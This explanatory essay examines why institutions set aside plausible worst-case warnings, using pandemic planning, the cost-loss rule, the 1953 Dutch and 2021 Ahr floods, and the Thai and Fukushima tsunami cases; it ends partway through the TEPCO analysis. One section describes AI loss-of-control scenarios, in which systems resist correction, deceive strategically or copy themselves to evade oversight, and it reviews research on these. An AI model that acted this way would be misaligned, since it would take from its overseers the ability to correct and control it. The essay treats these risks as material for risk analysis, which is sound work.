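# Why institutions discount plausible worst-case scenarios, and what this means for warnings of AI catastrophe

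## What is a plausible worst-case scenario, and what does it mean to discount one?

A worst-case scenario describes how a very bad outcome could come about, including what sets it off, how it unfolds and how many people it harms. Governments, armies, insurers and engineers write such scenarios to decide what to prepare for, and the British government has published a national register of them since 2008. Written scenarios have often not helped. Floods, tsunamis and pandemics have repeatedly struck after someone had told the authorities they could happen, and people who now warn of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) have reason to ask why earlier warnings had so little effect.

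In 2019 British officials had two planning scenarios for human infectious disease. They assumed 820,000 deaths in an influenza pandemic and 200 in an outbreak of any other new disease, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*. The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* reports that the United Kingdom had recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving Covid-19 by the end of 2023.

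The actual figure was about a thousand times higher than 200, but officials never offered the 200 as a forecast. Their papers asked readers to treat each entry as "a scenario, not a prediction". The harm came from departments using the number to set the scale of outbreak that anyone prepared for.

### Scenarios, forecasts and warnings

A forecast gives the likelihood of an event, which a scenario need not do. A warning is a message that a harm may occur, addressed to someone who could act on it. An engineer's account of how a dyke might give way is a scenario, and "a 5% chance that it gives way this winter" is a forecast. A letter to the mayor about the danger is a warning, whether or not it contains a number.

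A scenario has to be concrete, so events almost never follow it exactly, and it is always less probable than the whole class of events it represents. Critics who object that "it won't happen like that" are therefore usually right, but the objection is usually irrelevant because planners need to consider the chance of any event in the class that the same preparations would help against.

A scenario is plausible, however improbable, if it has an identifiable causal path that current evidence does not rule out. *What's The Worst Case?* (Curry, 2024) examines which climate scenarios are plausible. A series of major volcanic eruptions is unlikely but plausible, because scientists understand well how it would happen. Curry judges RCP8.5, the pathway of very high greenhouse-gas emissions behind many worst-case climate projections, to be implausible. Curry also distinguishes black swans, which lie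 outside everyone's regular expectations, from "pink flamingos", which experts knew about but ignored or judged negligible. Before accepting that a disaster was unforeseeable, we should usually check whether experts already knew it could happen.

Official usage somewhat blurs the line between plausibility and probability. The British term is "reasonable worst-case scenario", and the method papers that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released require it to be a "challenging yet plausible manifestation of the risk". The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, explains that its scenarios show the worst plausible version of a risk after officials have removed highly unlikely variations. Calling a scenario "reasonable" therefore already involves a judgement of probability. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) sets out five bands of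 likelihood, measured over five years for accidents and natural hazards and over two for deliberate attacks. The lowest band is below 0.2%. A plausible variation can be missing from the register because officials thought it too unlikely, and readers have no way to tell.

### From warning to response

Woocher (2008), in *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning*, describes early warning as a process in which analysts estimate where risks are rising, describe plausible scenarios, and get the analysis to people who can act on it, and finds the common picture of an alarm bell unhelpful. Specialists in conflict prevention speak of a "warning-response gap" between this work and preventive action. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, ask why recipients accept some warnings but ignore, disbelieve or fail to act on others. It helps to treat ignoring,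 disbelieving and failing to act as separate failures.

A warning has an effect only if someone gives it, it reaches a person with the power to act, and that person understands it, believes it and acts on it. Suppose an engineer suspects the dam above a town could fail.

- *Produced.* The engineer never writes the suspicion down, perhaps because the inspection form has no box for it. An investigator later finds nothing in the files, and everyone can honestly say that nobody warned them.
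- *Received.* The engineer writes a memo and a middle manager keeps it. The files now hold a warning, but the mayor has never seen it.
- *Understood.* The mayor reads "a 1% chance each year" and takes it to mean "not while I am in office", or pictures wet cellars where the engineer means a wall of water. The mayor will remember the warning as a mild one.
- *Believed.* The mayor understands perfectly well and thinks the engineer is angling for a bigger budget. This failure leaves traces of argument: requests for a second opinion, remarks about the engineer's record.
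- *Acted on.* The mayor believes every word and does nothing, for lack of money or legal authority, or because the repair costs more than the risk justifies.

People who receive a warning do not go through these steps in order. They call colleagues, wait to see what others do, and revise what they first understood. Distinguishing the steps is still useful because the right remedy depends on which step fails. A more alarming memo might get past the middle manager, but it would not help a mayor who already believes the warning and has no budget, and it could make a suspicious mayor more suspicious. A mayor who believes the warning may also be right not to spend money on it.

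### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have a simple rule for that last decision. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces it back to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström on the effectiveness of weather warnings. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *C* the cost of protecting against it, and *L* the loss if it strikes an unprotected victim. Protection costs *C* whatever happens. Going without costs *L* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, which averages out at *p* × *L*. Protection is the cheaper course when *C* is smaller than *p* × *L*, or in other words when

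*p* > *C*/*L*.

Suppose protection costs £2 million and the loss would be £1,000 million. The threshold is then 2/1,000, or 0.2%. If the probability of the loss is 1%, going without protection costs £10 million on average, so protection is worth buying. At 0.1%, going without costs only £1 million on average, so the authority is better off accepting the risk.

The thresholds in ordinary life are also low. Richardson lists estimates of *C*/*L* from earlier studies, with 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners and 0.125 for councils that grit winter roads. On a night with a one-in-seven chance of ice, the council should send out the lorries, although the road will probably stay clear. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, put the villagers' ratio in the fable at 0.1, so the boy would have been right to shout at a 10% chance of a wolf, even if this led to many false alarms (warnings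 that people act on when no harm was coming). They add that the rule prescribes the response that would work best on average, which may be far from how people actually respond.

The simple form of the rule assumes that protection works fully, that the decision-maker can measure the losses, and that the decision-maker is neutral about risk, caring only about average expense over the long run. Richardson shows what happens when each assumption fails.

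If protection would prevent only part of the loss, *L* should include only that part. A flood wall that costs 2 and saves 500 of the 1,000 has a threshold of 0.4% instead of 0.2%. Someone who doubts that a measure will work can therefore reasonably require a higher probability before paying for it.

When losses such as deaths have no price, the decision-maker can value outcomes by preference instead of money. The best outcome gets a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0. To value an outcome in between, the decision-maker imagines swapping it for a gamble between the best and the worst. Its value is the lowest chance of the best outcome at which they would accept the swap. The same threshold formula works with these values in place of costs, though a cabinet might not agree on them.

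Risk neutrality is the assumption that fits catastrophes worst. An airline that decides every day how much spare fuel to load can let its errors average out, but nobody faces enough national catastrophes to do the same. The notes for *Meteorology 5540*, a University of Utah weather course, caution that the chance of a disaster may fall below the cost-loss threshold even though the disaster would ruin a client who ignored it. Someone who fears ruin will pay for protection at a lower probability than *C*/*L*, and Richardson supposes that most forecast users are risk-averse in this way.

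### How small risks accumulate

The probability in the rule must cover the same stretch of time as the protection, and here intuition is poor. If a harm has probability *p* each year, the chance of getting through one year unharmed is 1 − *p*. Provided that the years are independent and *p* stays the same, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one disaster is

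1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 26% chance of happening at least once in 30 years. *Defining flood risks*, a page from the American flood insurance programme, gives homeowners this figure for the life of a 30-year mortgage. Before Covid-19, British officials estimated the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year, which comes to about 14% over five years and 60% over thirty.

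The choice of period can reverse a decision. In the example above, a 0.1% risk did not justify spending 2 on one year of protection. But if the same 2 buys a wall that stands for 30 years, the relevant probability is about 3%, some fifteen times the threshold. An official who considers only next year will reject the wall, even with correct arithmetic, because the calculation covers the wrong period.

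### When setting a scenario aside is an error

To discount a scenario is to give it less weight in a decision than the evidence and the stakes warrant. An authority can set a scenario aside without discounting it. Suppose protection costs 2 and the loss would be 1,000. If the authority has good grounds to put the probability at 0.1%, the expected loss is only 1, and spending nothing is a sound decision. At a well-grounded probability of 1%, the expected loss is 10, so an authority that spends nothing has discounted the scenario, unless it can point to something this calculation leaves out. The mistake will be in how it treated the probability, the loss or the cost of protection. Perhaps officials rounded 1% down to zero, left out losses that would fall on other people, or priced only the most expensive form of protection.

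That last mistake is easy to overlook because *C* depends on which measure the authority is considering. Someone who says a risk is "too unlikely to plan for" has usually weighed it against one particular plan. A flood too improbable to justify a wall may still justify a river gauge and a list of telephone numbers.

A disaster does not by itself show that the earlier decision was wrong. If a thousand towns each faced an unrelated 0.1% risk of losing 1,000, and all of them declined to spend 2 on protection that would prevent the loss, disaster would strike one town on average. Their total loss would average 1,000, while protecting them all would have cost 2,000, so declining would be the better policy. Yet investigators of that disaster would find a warning on file, a cheap remedy, and an official who turned it down. Nobody would investigate the other 999 towns, where officials did the same.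 If the risk were 1% instead, declining would be a bad policy, with an average total loss of 10,000 against a cost of 2,000, but officials in about 990 towns would still feel that events had proved them right.

Scholars of conflict have warned against judging by the outcome in this way. In an endorsement of *Warning about War*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto's book on conflict warnings, the political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch objects that people in popular debate often treat conflicts and disasters as predictable and blame politicians for failing to act. He says they pay little attention to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as obvious once it has happened. According to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), Meyer began the project wondering whether the research literature exaggerates the quality of the warnings and underrates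 the difficulty of knowing whom to believe.

Decision-makers can be judged fairly only on what they knew, or could easily have found out, at the time. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry based its criticism of the 2019 scenarios on the earlier coronavirus outbreaks of SARS and MERS, which had made such a pandemic foreseeable, rather than on the death toll.

### Scenarios of AI catastrophe

Warnings of AI catastrophe mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) sorts the possible crises into four classes: biological harm, cyber harm, loss of control, and concentration of power. Scenarios within a class can differ in whether anyone intends the outcome, how many people have access to the capability, and whether a human approves the decisive step.

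Deliberate misuse is the easier kind of scenario to picture. Someone who wants to start an epidemic lacks the skill to make the pathogen, and an AI system supplies the missing knowledge. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, covers this possibility and the chance that AI helps existing experts devise new agents. In the cyber version, AI automates attacks, which makes them faster and lets less skilled people launch them, as the UK government notes in its 2026 guide. The survey classes such capabilities as low-probability, high-impact risks, though one anonymous participant answered that the harm was already severe.

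Loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot readily stop or correct them, does not require an attacker. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a passive form from an active one. In the passive form, people hand over more and more decisions, under competitive pressure or out of trust, until nobody understands those decisions well enough to intervene. In the active form, a system works around human oversight. The usual argument for expecting the active form is that when a system pursues a goal over many steps, almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running, has more resources and avoids interference. A sufficiently capable system could therefore come to resist correction even though nobody designed it to.

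Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experimental studies of properties that such a system would need, including strategic deception and the ability to copy itself, and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". The rating describes the strength and direction of the evidence, and they state that a weak rating does not make the event unlikely. Their main reservation is that the experiments took place in artificial settings, so none of them supports strong conclusions about systems in real use. They also concede that striking results attract more attention than null results, which probably tilts their sample towards alarming findings. However, the review may understate what current systems can do, because the systems it covers date from mid-2025 or earlier and, as it acknowledges, are a generation behind the frontier.

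Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) published a broader assessment in February, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Computer Weekly reported that they judged AI systems not yet able to cause a loss of control, and found too little evidence to say when or how systems would become able to. Experts' views of the likelihood vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*. Unlike river floods and influenza pandemics, a catastrophic loss of control has no base rate, meaning a record of how often such events have happened. Anyone who wants to apply the cost-loss rule to it must therefore first argue for a value of *p*, from the causal path and from experiments of the kind that Uuk and colleagues reviewed.

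## Why were predicted floods in the Netherlands and Germany not prepared for?

Floods ought to be among the easier disasters to prepare for, because engineers can estimate *p* from records of past water levels. But the Dutch authorities had a reasonable estimate before the North Sea flood of 1953 and did little with it, and the estimate for the Ahr valley, in western Germany, was badly wrong before the flood of July 2021.

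### The Dutch dikes before 1953

On the night of 31 January 1953 a storm surge broke through the dikes of the south-western Netherlands and killed 1,836 people in the country. Johan van Veen, who headed a research department at Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency for public water works, had reported since the late 1930s that many of those dikes were too low.

Until then, Dutch engineers had relied on the highest water level anyone had measured. *The development of the Dutch Flood safety strategy* (Voorendt, 2015) describes how a committee that studied the surge of January 1916 found that wind had raised the sea by at most 2.80 metres in 30 years of measurements at Hook of Holland. The committee assumed that wind could never raise it further. In 1939 van Veen's colleague Pieter Wemelsfelder published a better method. He took about 17,500 high waters from the records of 1888 to 1937 and counted,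 in steps of ten centimetres, how many times a year on average the sea had exceeded each level. On a logarithmic scale the counts fell close to a straight line, so each further step in height divided the frequency by roughly the same factor. Wemelsfelder could extend the line past the highest flood on record to estimate how often higher floods would occur.

The Storm Surge Committee, which the minister appointed in 1939 and which included van Veen, accepted a risk of roughly 30% that the sea would exceed a given level at least once in a century. The sea exceeds such a level about once in 280 years on average. At Hook of Holland, the committee put this level at about 4 metres above the Dutch datum, which is close to mean sea level. The highest level measured there had been 3.28 metres.

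In 1944 van Veen told two of his staff, Kuin and Stroband, to check whether the sea dikes of Zeeland, the province in the far south-west, could withstand a surge of this kind. They reported in June 1946, in *Overzicht van de Zeeuwsche Hoofdwaterkeeringen*, that in places the dikes fell considerably short. According to Voorendt, almost 60 kilometres of dike were below the required height, by up to 1.30 metres. Kuin and Stroband based their calculations on a surge in the year 2000, because they supposed that improving all the country's dikes would take until then. They added that the danger was already just as great, and that the chance of 1/333 a year was real and scientific, not a gloomy fantasy. Over the 54 years to 2000, that is a chance of about 15%. The risk to the weakest dikes was higher, since a smaller and more frequent surge could overtop them.

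### Why the authorities did not raise them

Money was short, and other work came first. The Dutch flood museum, the Watersnoodmuseum, writes in *High Tide* that politicians concentrated on rebuilding the country after the war. Some of that rebuilding was work on dikes. Allied forces had breached the sea dikes of the island of Walcheren in 1944 to flood it, and closing those gaps drew attention away from weak dikes that had not yet failed.

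Responsibility was also divided. The Correspondent, a Dutch journalism site, counts 263 bodies that managed water at the time, many of them short of funds. Each looked after its own stretch, and the state had tried and failed to make them cooperate. Rijkswaterstaat kept the 1946 report secret, so people living behind the weak dikes could not use it to press for repairs. Around the same time, the government assured parliament that nobody needed to worry about the sea rising above the dikes.

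Many engineers would have believed this reassurance. No threatening surge had come since 1916, and the historians de la Bruhèze, Lintsen and colleagues (1998) conclude in *Techniek in Nederland in de twintigste eeuw* that this had made even engineers complacent. They found that every edition of a standard textbook until 1953 described breaches caused by water pouring over a dike as a thing of the past.

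The remedies van Veen proposed may have made his warning easier to reject. According to Meyer's (2022) review of Willem van der Ham's biography *Johan van Veen, meester van de zee*, van Veen first proposed combining higher dikes with dams across several inland waters, but his superiors set these plans aside as too radical. During the war he proposed a new course for the mouths of the Rhine and the Meuse. He then presented this as part of a scheme to close the whole coast from Zeeland to the far north, which the heads of Rijkswaterstaat dismissed as castles in the air.

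A rough calculation with the cost-loss rule shows why the choice of remedy matters. Voorendt puts the economic loss of 1953 at 1.5 billion guilders. If a loss on this scale had a 1 in 333 chance of happening each year, the expected loss over the 54 years to 2000 would be about 15% of 1.5 billion, or 225 million guilders, not counting deaths. That sum might have justified raising 60 kilometres of dike. On money alone, it would not have justified the great dams, which later estimates put at 1.5 billion guilders or more. The dams, however, also guarded against a far larger flood in the densely populated province of South Holland. An official could reasonably have thought the dams too expensive, but their expense was no reason to leave the weakest dikes as they were.

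### How far the popular story holds up

According to The Correspondent, van Veen predicted the flood for 20 years and almost nobody listened. His director-general locked the 1946 report in a cupboard. A magazine dropped an interview with him in 1952 because the editor thought he was a panic-monger. His plan for damming the estuaries reached the minister on 29 January 1953, two days before the dikes broke.

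Others besides van Veen took the danger seriously. Wemelsfelder supplied the statistics and an official committee adopted them. From 1940 engineers used the committee's levels for new dikes and for reinforcing old ones in the province of North Brabant. An engineering paper of 1953, *The Disaster in the Netherlands Caused by the Storm Flood*, maintains that work to restore safety had begun but the surge came before it was finished. The 1946 report was also read more widely than the story of the cupboard implies. Zeeland's own water authority supplied the drawings for it, and its chief engineer stressed that many dikes now stood lower than the drawings showed. In the covering letter, van Veen's department proposed sending copies to Zeeland. It also conceded that extending Wemelsfelder's line beyond the data was open to challenge, which gave sceptical readers grounds for objecting.

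Sources disagree about how Johan van Veen came to be called "Dr. Cassandra", after the Trojan princess whose true prophecies nobody believed. Meyer writes that van Veen's superiors called him that, while the Watersnoodmuseum's *The history of the Delta Works* states that he chose it as a pseudonym for articles in an engineering journal.

The date of van Veen's last plan has little to do with why people died. By then a new director-general had asked him for a proposal, so at least one superior was listening. He submitted a rough sketch, not a technical design, according to the Design Museum's *Ominous advice regarding closing off Zeeland*. The committee that took up his ideas after the flood, and set new safety standards for the dikes, expected the dams to take 25 years, so reading the plan sooner could not have prevented the flood.

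The better opportunity to prepare came between 1946 and 1953, when Rijkswaterstaat had a list of weak dikes. Van der Ham rejects the usual excuse, the war and its aftermath, in *Watersnoodramp van 1953 was te voorkomen* ("The 1953 flood disaster was preventable") (van der Ham, 2003). According to Voorendt's summary, Rijkswaterstaat, the water boards and the local authorities knew very well how bad the dikes were and did not act adequately. The excuse is convincing for the war years but less so for the years that followed. By 1950 the Dutch had closed off two river branches, mainly to keep salt water out, which shows that they could find money and labour for water works they considered urgent. In the dam example, this corresponds to a mayor who receives the warning and largely believes it but does not act on it adequately.

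### The floods missing from the Ahr record

On 14 and 15 July 2021, the Ahr, a small tributary of the Rhine in a narrow valley, flooded and killed 134 people. *Causes of the exceptionally high number of fatalities in the Ahr valley* (Rhein and Kreibich, 2025) used the public prosecutor's file on each death to compare where people died with the official hazard map for an extreme flood, and found that 75% of the deaths occurred outside the marked zones.

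The map was based on flow records that began in 1947, so it left out the great floods of 1804 and 1910. The table compares flows at Altenahr, a village in the middle of the valley. Rhein and Kreibich report the reconstructed flow for 1804, and the other figures come from *A multi-disciplinary analysis of the exceptional flood event of July 2021* (Mohr, Ehret and colleagues, 2023).

| Flood at Altenahr | Flow (cubic metres per second) |
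|---|---|
| Highest in the gauge record before 2021 | 236 |
| Statistical estimate of the 100-year flood | 241 |
| 1804, reconstructed | 1,090 |
| July 2021, estimated | about 1,000 |

The gauge record that Mohr and colleagues list covers the 74 years from 1946 to 2019 and contains no flood anywhere near 1,000 cubic metres per second. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a flood with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 48% chance (0.99⁷⁴) of not happening in 74 years. Even at 4% a year, the chance of seeing none would be about one in twenty. To estimate the likelihood of rare floods, hydrologists have to assume that these floods follow the same pattern as common ones. Wemelsfelder's line rested on a similar assumption and gave the Dutch a useful warning, but on the Ahr, the 74 years of ordinary floods produced a 100-year estimate only a quarter the size of the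 2021 flood.

The historical record suggests a different frequency. From 1804 to 2021, the Ahr had two floods of about 1,000 cubic metres per second, one in the first year and one in the last. That is roughly one a century, but this figure is too high because the period starts in 1804 only because a flood happened then, and it also ends with a flood. It is fairer to use the 217-year gap between the two floods, which suggests a chance nearer 0.5% a year, although a single gap cannot support a precise figure.

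Some estimates are much lower. *Flood-related fatalities during the flood of July 2021 in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany* (Thieken, Zenker and Bubeck, 2023) cites one that a flow like that of 2021 occurs far less than once in 1,000 years. The flood of 1804 does not rule out a yearly chance of 0.1%, which would still give about a 20% chance of another such flood in the 217 years before 2021. It does count against the very low estimates, because a yearly chance of 0.01% would give only about a 2% chance over the same period. Even 0.5% a year is a serious risk for planning, since it comes to about 14% over 30 years, and a map of extreme floods should have shown it.

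Using the older floods would not have made the map accurate everywhere. The water at Altenahr reached an estimated 7.29 metres in 1804 and about 10.2 metres in 2021, although the flows were similar. Debris may explain part of the difference, since Thieken and colleagues note that blocked bridges held back the water and raised its level in 2021. In neighbouring North Rhine-Westphalia, where the extreme scenario is a flood that comes about once in 1,000 years, the maps showed no danger at around half of the 49 places where people died.

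### The warnings of July 2021

People can survive a flood missing from planners' maps if someone evacuates them in time. The German weather service began warning on 11 July about a low-pressure system that could cause floods. A forecast published 24 hours before the flood gave a maximum of 5.74 metres at Altenahr, which was about four and a half metres too low. But the forecast level was still two metres higher than any the valley's officials had dealt with, since the highest there in recent decades was 3.71 metres, in 2016.

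The river started rising on the morning of 14 July, and the district of Ahrweiler issued a flood warning in the early afternoon. At around 16:00, according to newspaper reports that Rhein and Kreibich cite, the water covered a campsite upstream at Dorsel, where nobody had warned the campers. The first deaths in the valley happened there. The authorities did not declare a state of emergency in the municipality of Altenahr and ask people within 50 metres of the river to leave until 23:09, when the water was dangerously high. Between one and two in the morning, about nine hours after the campsite flooded, the peak reached Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler and Sinzig, where most of the victims died.

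The planning failure probably made the warning failure worse. Officials use hazard maps to decide whom to evacuate, and Rhein and Kreibich think the map gave people outside its zones a false sense of security. Still, the two failures need different remedies. A better map alone would not have brought the evacuation order forward, and a more accurate forecast would have given the river's height at the gauge but not the streets it would reach.

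In surveys of the affected areas after the flood, 29% of respondents in Rhineland-Palatinate, the state that includes the Ahr valley, and 35% in North Rhine-Westphalia said they had received no warning. Many of those who had received one did not grasp what was coming. Thieken and colleagues report that in North Rhine-Westphalia about half of those who received a warning did not know what to do, and only 15% had expected a severe flood.

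Using files on the 49 deaths in that state, Thieken and colleagues attribute around a third of them partly to a lack of warning, and most of the others to people underestimating the danger. Fourteen people died in basements while checking pumps or other equipment, or trying to limit or repair the damage. Public advice on floods had encouraged residents to protect their property, which makes sense when a large river rises over days, but in a flash flood even shallow water can hold a cellar door shut. Rhein and Kreibich therefore recommend that flash flood warnings include advice to leave belongings and go upstairs, and that authorities evacuate early anyone who cannot manage the stairs alone.

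## Why were tsunami warnings set aside in Thailand and at Fukushima?

Great tsunamis can be even rarer than the floods missing from the Ahr record, so anyone who warns of one has to rely on a few old earthquakes. A meteorologist in Thailand gave such a warning in 1998, with more certainty than the evidence allowed. When engineers at a Japanese power company warned in 2008 of a tsunami with a calculated height of 15.707 metres, their superior asked for more research.

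### Smith Dharmasaroja's warning

Smith Dharmasaroja, an electrical engineer who had run Thailand's Meteorological Department, taught himself seismology. *His Warning Ignored, Thai Meteorologist Now Plays Key Role* (Barta, 2005) reports that every Pacific tsunami he studied had begun with an earthquake of magnitude 7.4 or more. Such earthquakes were almost unheard of near Thailand, but pressure was building along the region's faults. Smith concluded that one was inevitable and that the resulting tsunami would probably hit the resort island of Phuket. Few scientists agreed. Others thought that nearby earthquakes were too small to cause a tsunami and that Sumatra would shield the coast from larger ones.

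Smith wrote to local officials in 1993, but nothing happened. In 1998, after a tsunami killed more than 1,000 people in Papua New Guinea, he said publicly, "I reaffirm that a tsunami is going to occur for sure." Villagers on the west coast thought he meant immediately and fled to the hills, causing traffic accidents. Tourists checked out of their hotels, and Phuket's governor at the time, Jadet Insawang, says that more than 10,000 cancelled their trips. The head of the island's tourism association thought the prediction was a joke. Officials sent out pickup trucks with loudspeakers to calm people on the beaches and warned Smith to stay away from Phuket.

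Smith retired in 1999. The American broadcaster VOA reported that he "was pushed to retire", though according to Barta he had only a year left to serve when he spoke out. On 26 December 2004 a tsunami killed nearly 5,400 people on the Thai coast. Within a week the prime minister brought Smith back as a vice minister to set up a national warning office.

### Did "for sure" hurt the warning?

Smith gave no date, so his claim was defensible over a long enough period. But his listeners had to decide what to do that week. If a great tsunami reached this coast once every 500 years on average, for example, the chance in any one week would be about 1 in 26,000, which does not justify cancelling a holiday. The chance over 30 years would be about 6%, which could easily justify sirens and signs to higher ground. Smith was calling for a warning system, but because he said a tsunami would come "for sure",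 people behaved as if it were on its way. The panic hurt the tourist trade, and when no wave came, Smith seemed to have raised a false alarm, although nothing had yet shown his prediction to be wrong.

In 2005, Jadet still maintained that it was wrong to speak out in this way without direct evidence of an imminent tsunami, and asked, "What would you do if you were the governor?" He had a fair case for telling people that they could stay on the beach, but it didn't justify dropping the separate question of whether the coast needed a warning system.

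The wording of the 1998 speech cannot fully explain the inaction, because the letters of 1993 caused no panic and also achieved nothing. A more careful speech might have gone unnoticed too. The overstatement probably did more to discredit Smith than to cause the inaction.

His treatment may also have influenced what forecasters did in 2004. The Meteorological Department knew about an hour before the waves arrived that there had been an earthquake and that it might cause a tsunami. According to Fox News, the department said it could not tell how large the waves would be and was reluctant to issue a warning that might harm tourism and anger the government. Smith, who was not a neutral witness, gave a broadly similar explanation, saying the staff feared blame for a wrong forecast.

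In December 2005 Smith, by then in office, complained to CBS News that hotels were spending billions of baht on rebuilding but would not spend about 500,000 more on a small warning system. In 2007, when he chaired the national warning centre and was responsible for warnings himself, a magnitude 8.4 earthquake struck off Sumatra. The centre issued no early alert, and three hours later told people there was no cause for alarm. LIRNEasia's *Tsunami alert wasn't needed, says NDWC* (2007) reports that Smith defended the delay as the result of thorough analysis.

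Smith's later predictions were weaker. The Thaiger's *Dr Smith warns of tsunami risk in Phuket, Andaman region* reports that he told some 2,000 school administrators to prepare for possible disasters in 2012, but no great tsunami hit Thailand that year. Anyone who keeps warning of a rare event will be right eventually, so Smith's one success is weak evidence that he could predict timing, but stronger evidence that he was right about the cause. The Australian seismologist Phil Cummins told Barta that one would have had to dig through very old records and extrapolate to see the danger, "but he was correct."

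### What TEPCO knew

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) put the buildings of reactors 1 to 4 at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, on ground 10 metres above the local port datum. It put the pumps that drew in seawater for cooling at 4 metres. TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* gives the original design height for a tsunami as 3.1 metres. In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for estimating tsunamis at nuclear plants. TEPCO used it to calculate heights of 5.4 to 5.7 metres, and raised some pumps.

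Five months later a government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, published a long-term assessment of the Japan Trench, where one plate of the earth's crust slides under another. Since 1600 the trench had produced three earthquakes of about magnitude 8 that caused great tsunamis, none of them off Fukushima. The Headquarters judged that the next one could happen anywhere along the trench. Three in 400 years is a yearly chance of 0.75%, or about 20% over 30 years. The Headquarters put the chance for any particular stretch of about 200 kilometres at about 6% over 30 years, or roughly 0.2% a year.

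The civil engineers' method assumed that no such earthquake would happen off Fukushima, because none was on record there. As on the Ahr, the lack of a recorded event was poor evidence of safety. If the yearly chance of such an earthquake was 0.2%, a 400-year record had about a 45% chance of containing none.

The most detailed account of the assessment's weaknesses, and of what TEPCO did next, is a Tokyo High Court judgment of June 2025, which the Courts of Japan have published in full. Japan's Cabinet Office would have preferred the Headquarters not to release the assessment, because no geological survey supported the claim about places without a record. The Cabinet Office settled for a sentence in the preface about the margin of error. In 2003 the Headquarters graded its confidence in the location and the probability as C, on a scale from A to D.

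In August 2002 the nuclear regulator asked TEPCO to calculate what such an earthquake off Fukushima would do to the plant. A TEPCO engineer resisted for about 40 minutes and was left to ask a member of the Headquarters' committee how it had reached its view. TEPCO then told the regulator that it would deal with the assessment in long-term research on tsunami probabilities, and the regulator did not object.

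In 2006, new guidelines led the regulator to order operators to recheck their plants, which raised the question again. TEPCO's civil engineers decided they had to use the assessment, mainly because a seismologist who strongly supported it would review the results. A TEPCO subsidiary took a model of the 1896 earthquake and moved it from farther north to the trench off Fukushima, looking for the position that would send the highest wave to the plant. In March 2008 the subsidiary reported a height of 15.7 metres at the southern edge of the site.

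### The request for more study

On 10 June the engineers presented this figure to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division. It surprised everyone who had not already seen it. To keep the water out with a wall alone, TEPCO would have had to build one about 10 metres high on ground already 10 metres above sea level. Muto questioned the evidence and told the engineers to look into permits for an offshore breakwater. Later that summer he decided that TEPCO would first ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the matter, then build whatever the study called for.

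TEPCO has called the 15.7-metre figure a trial calculation without a reasonable source model, meaning that nobody knew what kind of earthquake, if any, the trench off Fukushima could produce. The engineers had borrowed a model from elsewhere, and their leader told Muto that there was no seismological basis for choosing it. Experts also disagreed about where such earthquakes could happen. In a 2004 survey by the civil engineers' society, six seismologists gave an average weight of 0.6 to the view that they could happen anywhere along the trench, and 0.4 to the view that they would recur only where they had happened before.

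These objections cast serious doubt on the exact height, but not on the conclusion that water could reach the reactor buildings. A second calculation, using a model of the 1677 earthquake, still put the wave more than 3 metres above the ground at the buildings. In a second survey in 2008, eight seismologists gave only about a third of the weight to the view that the danger was confined to the locations of past earthquakes.

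Muto's staff explained the decision to other nuclear operators in a short paper, conceding that nobody could refute the assessment and adding that TEPCO could not complete the necessary works quickly. The society would revise its method in about three years, and the companies would take whatever measures they could in the meantime. At Japan Atomic Power, which ran the Tokai No. 2 plant to the south, someone asked whether it was all right to delay like this, but the company went along.

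The warning reached TEPCO's top management in a vague form. At a meeting in February 2009 that the president attended, a senior manager said some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres could come. Nobody asked who they were or why they thought so. That year TEPCO repeated its calculation by the old method, with newer data on tides and the seabed, and prepared for 6.1 metres. When research on a great tsunami of the year 869 raised further doubts, TEPCO referred those to the society as well.

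TEPCO reported the 15.7-metre result to the regulator on 7 March 2011, nearly three years after receiving it, according to the Supreme Court of Japan's *業務上過失致死傷被告事件* (2025), its decision in a criminal case over the accident. Four days later, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake, far larger than the one the assessment had described, sent a wave over the 10-metre ground. Reactors 1 to 3 lost the power they needed for cooling, and their cores were damaged.

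### Was it reasonable to wait?

A request for more study is an easy way to set a warning aside, because nobody has to say that the warning is wrong. It can also be the right decision. Suppose a study takes *t* years and has a chance *q* of showing that protection costing *C* is unnecessary. Waiting then saves *q* × *C* on average. It also leaves the plant exposed, at an average cost of about *p* × *t* × *L*, where *p* is the yearly probability of the disaster and *L* the loss. Waiting pays only if

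*q* × *C* > *p* × *t* × *L*.

A court later put TEPCO's losses at 13.3 trillion yen. If a 50 billion yen sea wall would have prevented them, and the study had an even chance of showing the wall to be unnecessary, waiting for the study would save 25 billion yen on average. On these assumptions, the table shows the cost of waiting three years at different estimates of *p*.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly probability | Average cost of waiting three years |
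|---|---|---|
| Government assessment of 2002 | about 0.2% | about 80 billion yen |
| TEPCO's analysis of 2004 | just under 1 in 100,000 | about 0.4 billion yen |
| TEPCO's second analysis, delivered after the accident | just under 1 in 10,000 | about 4 billion yen |

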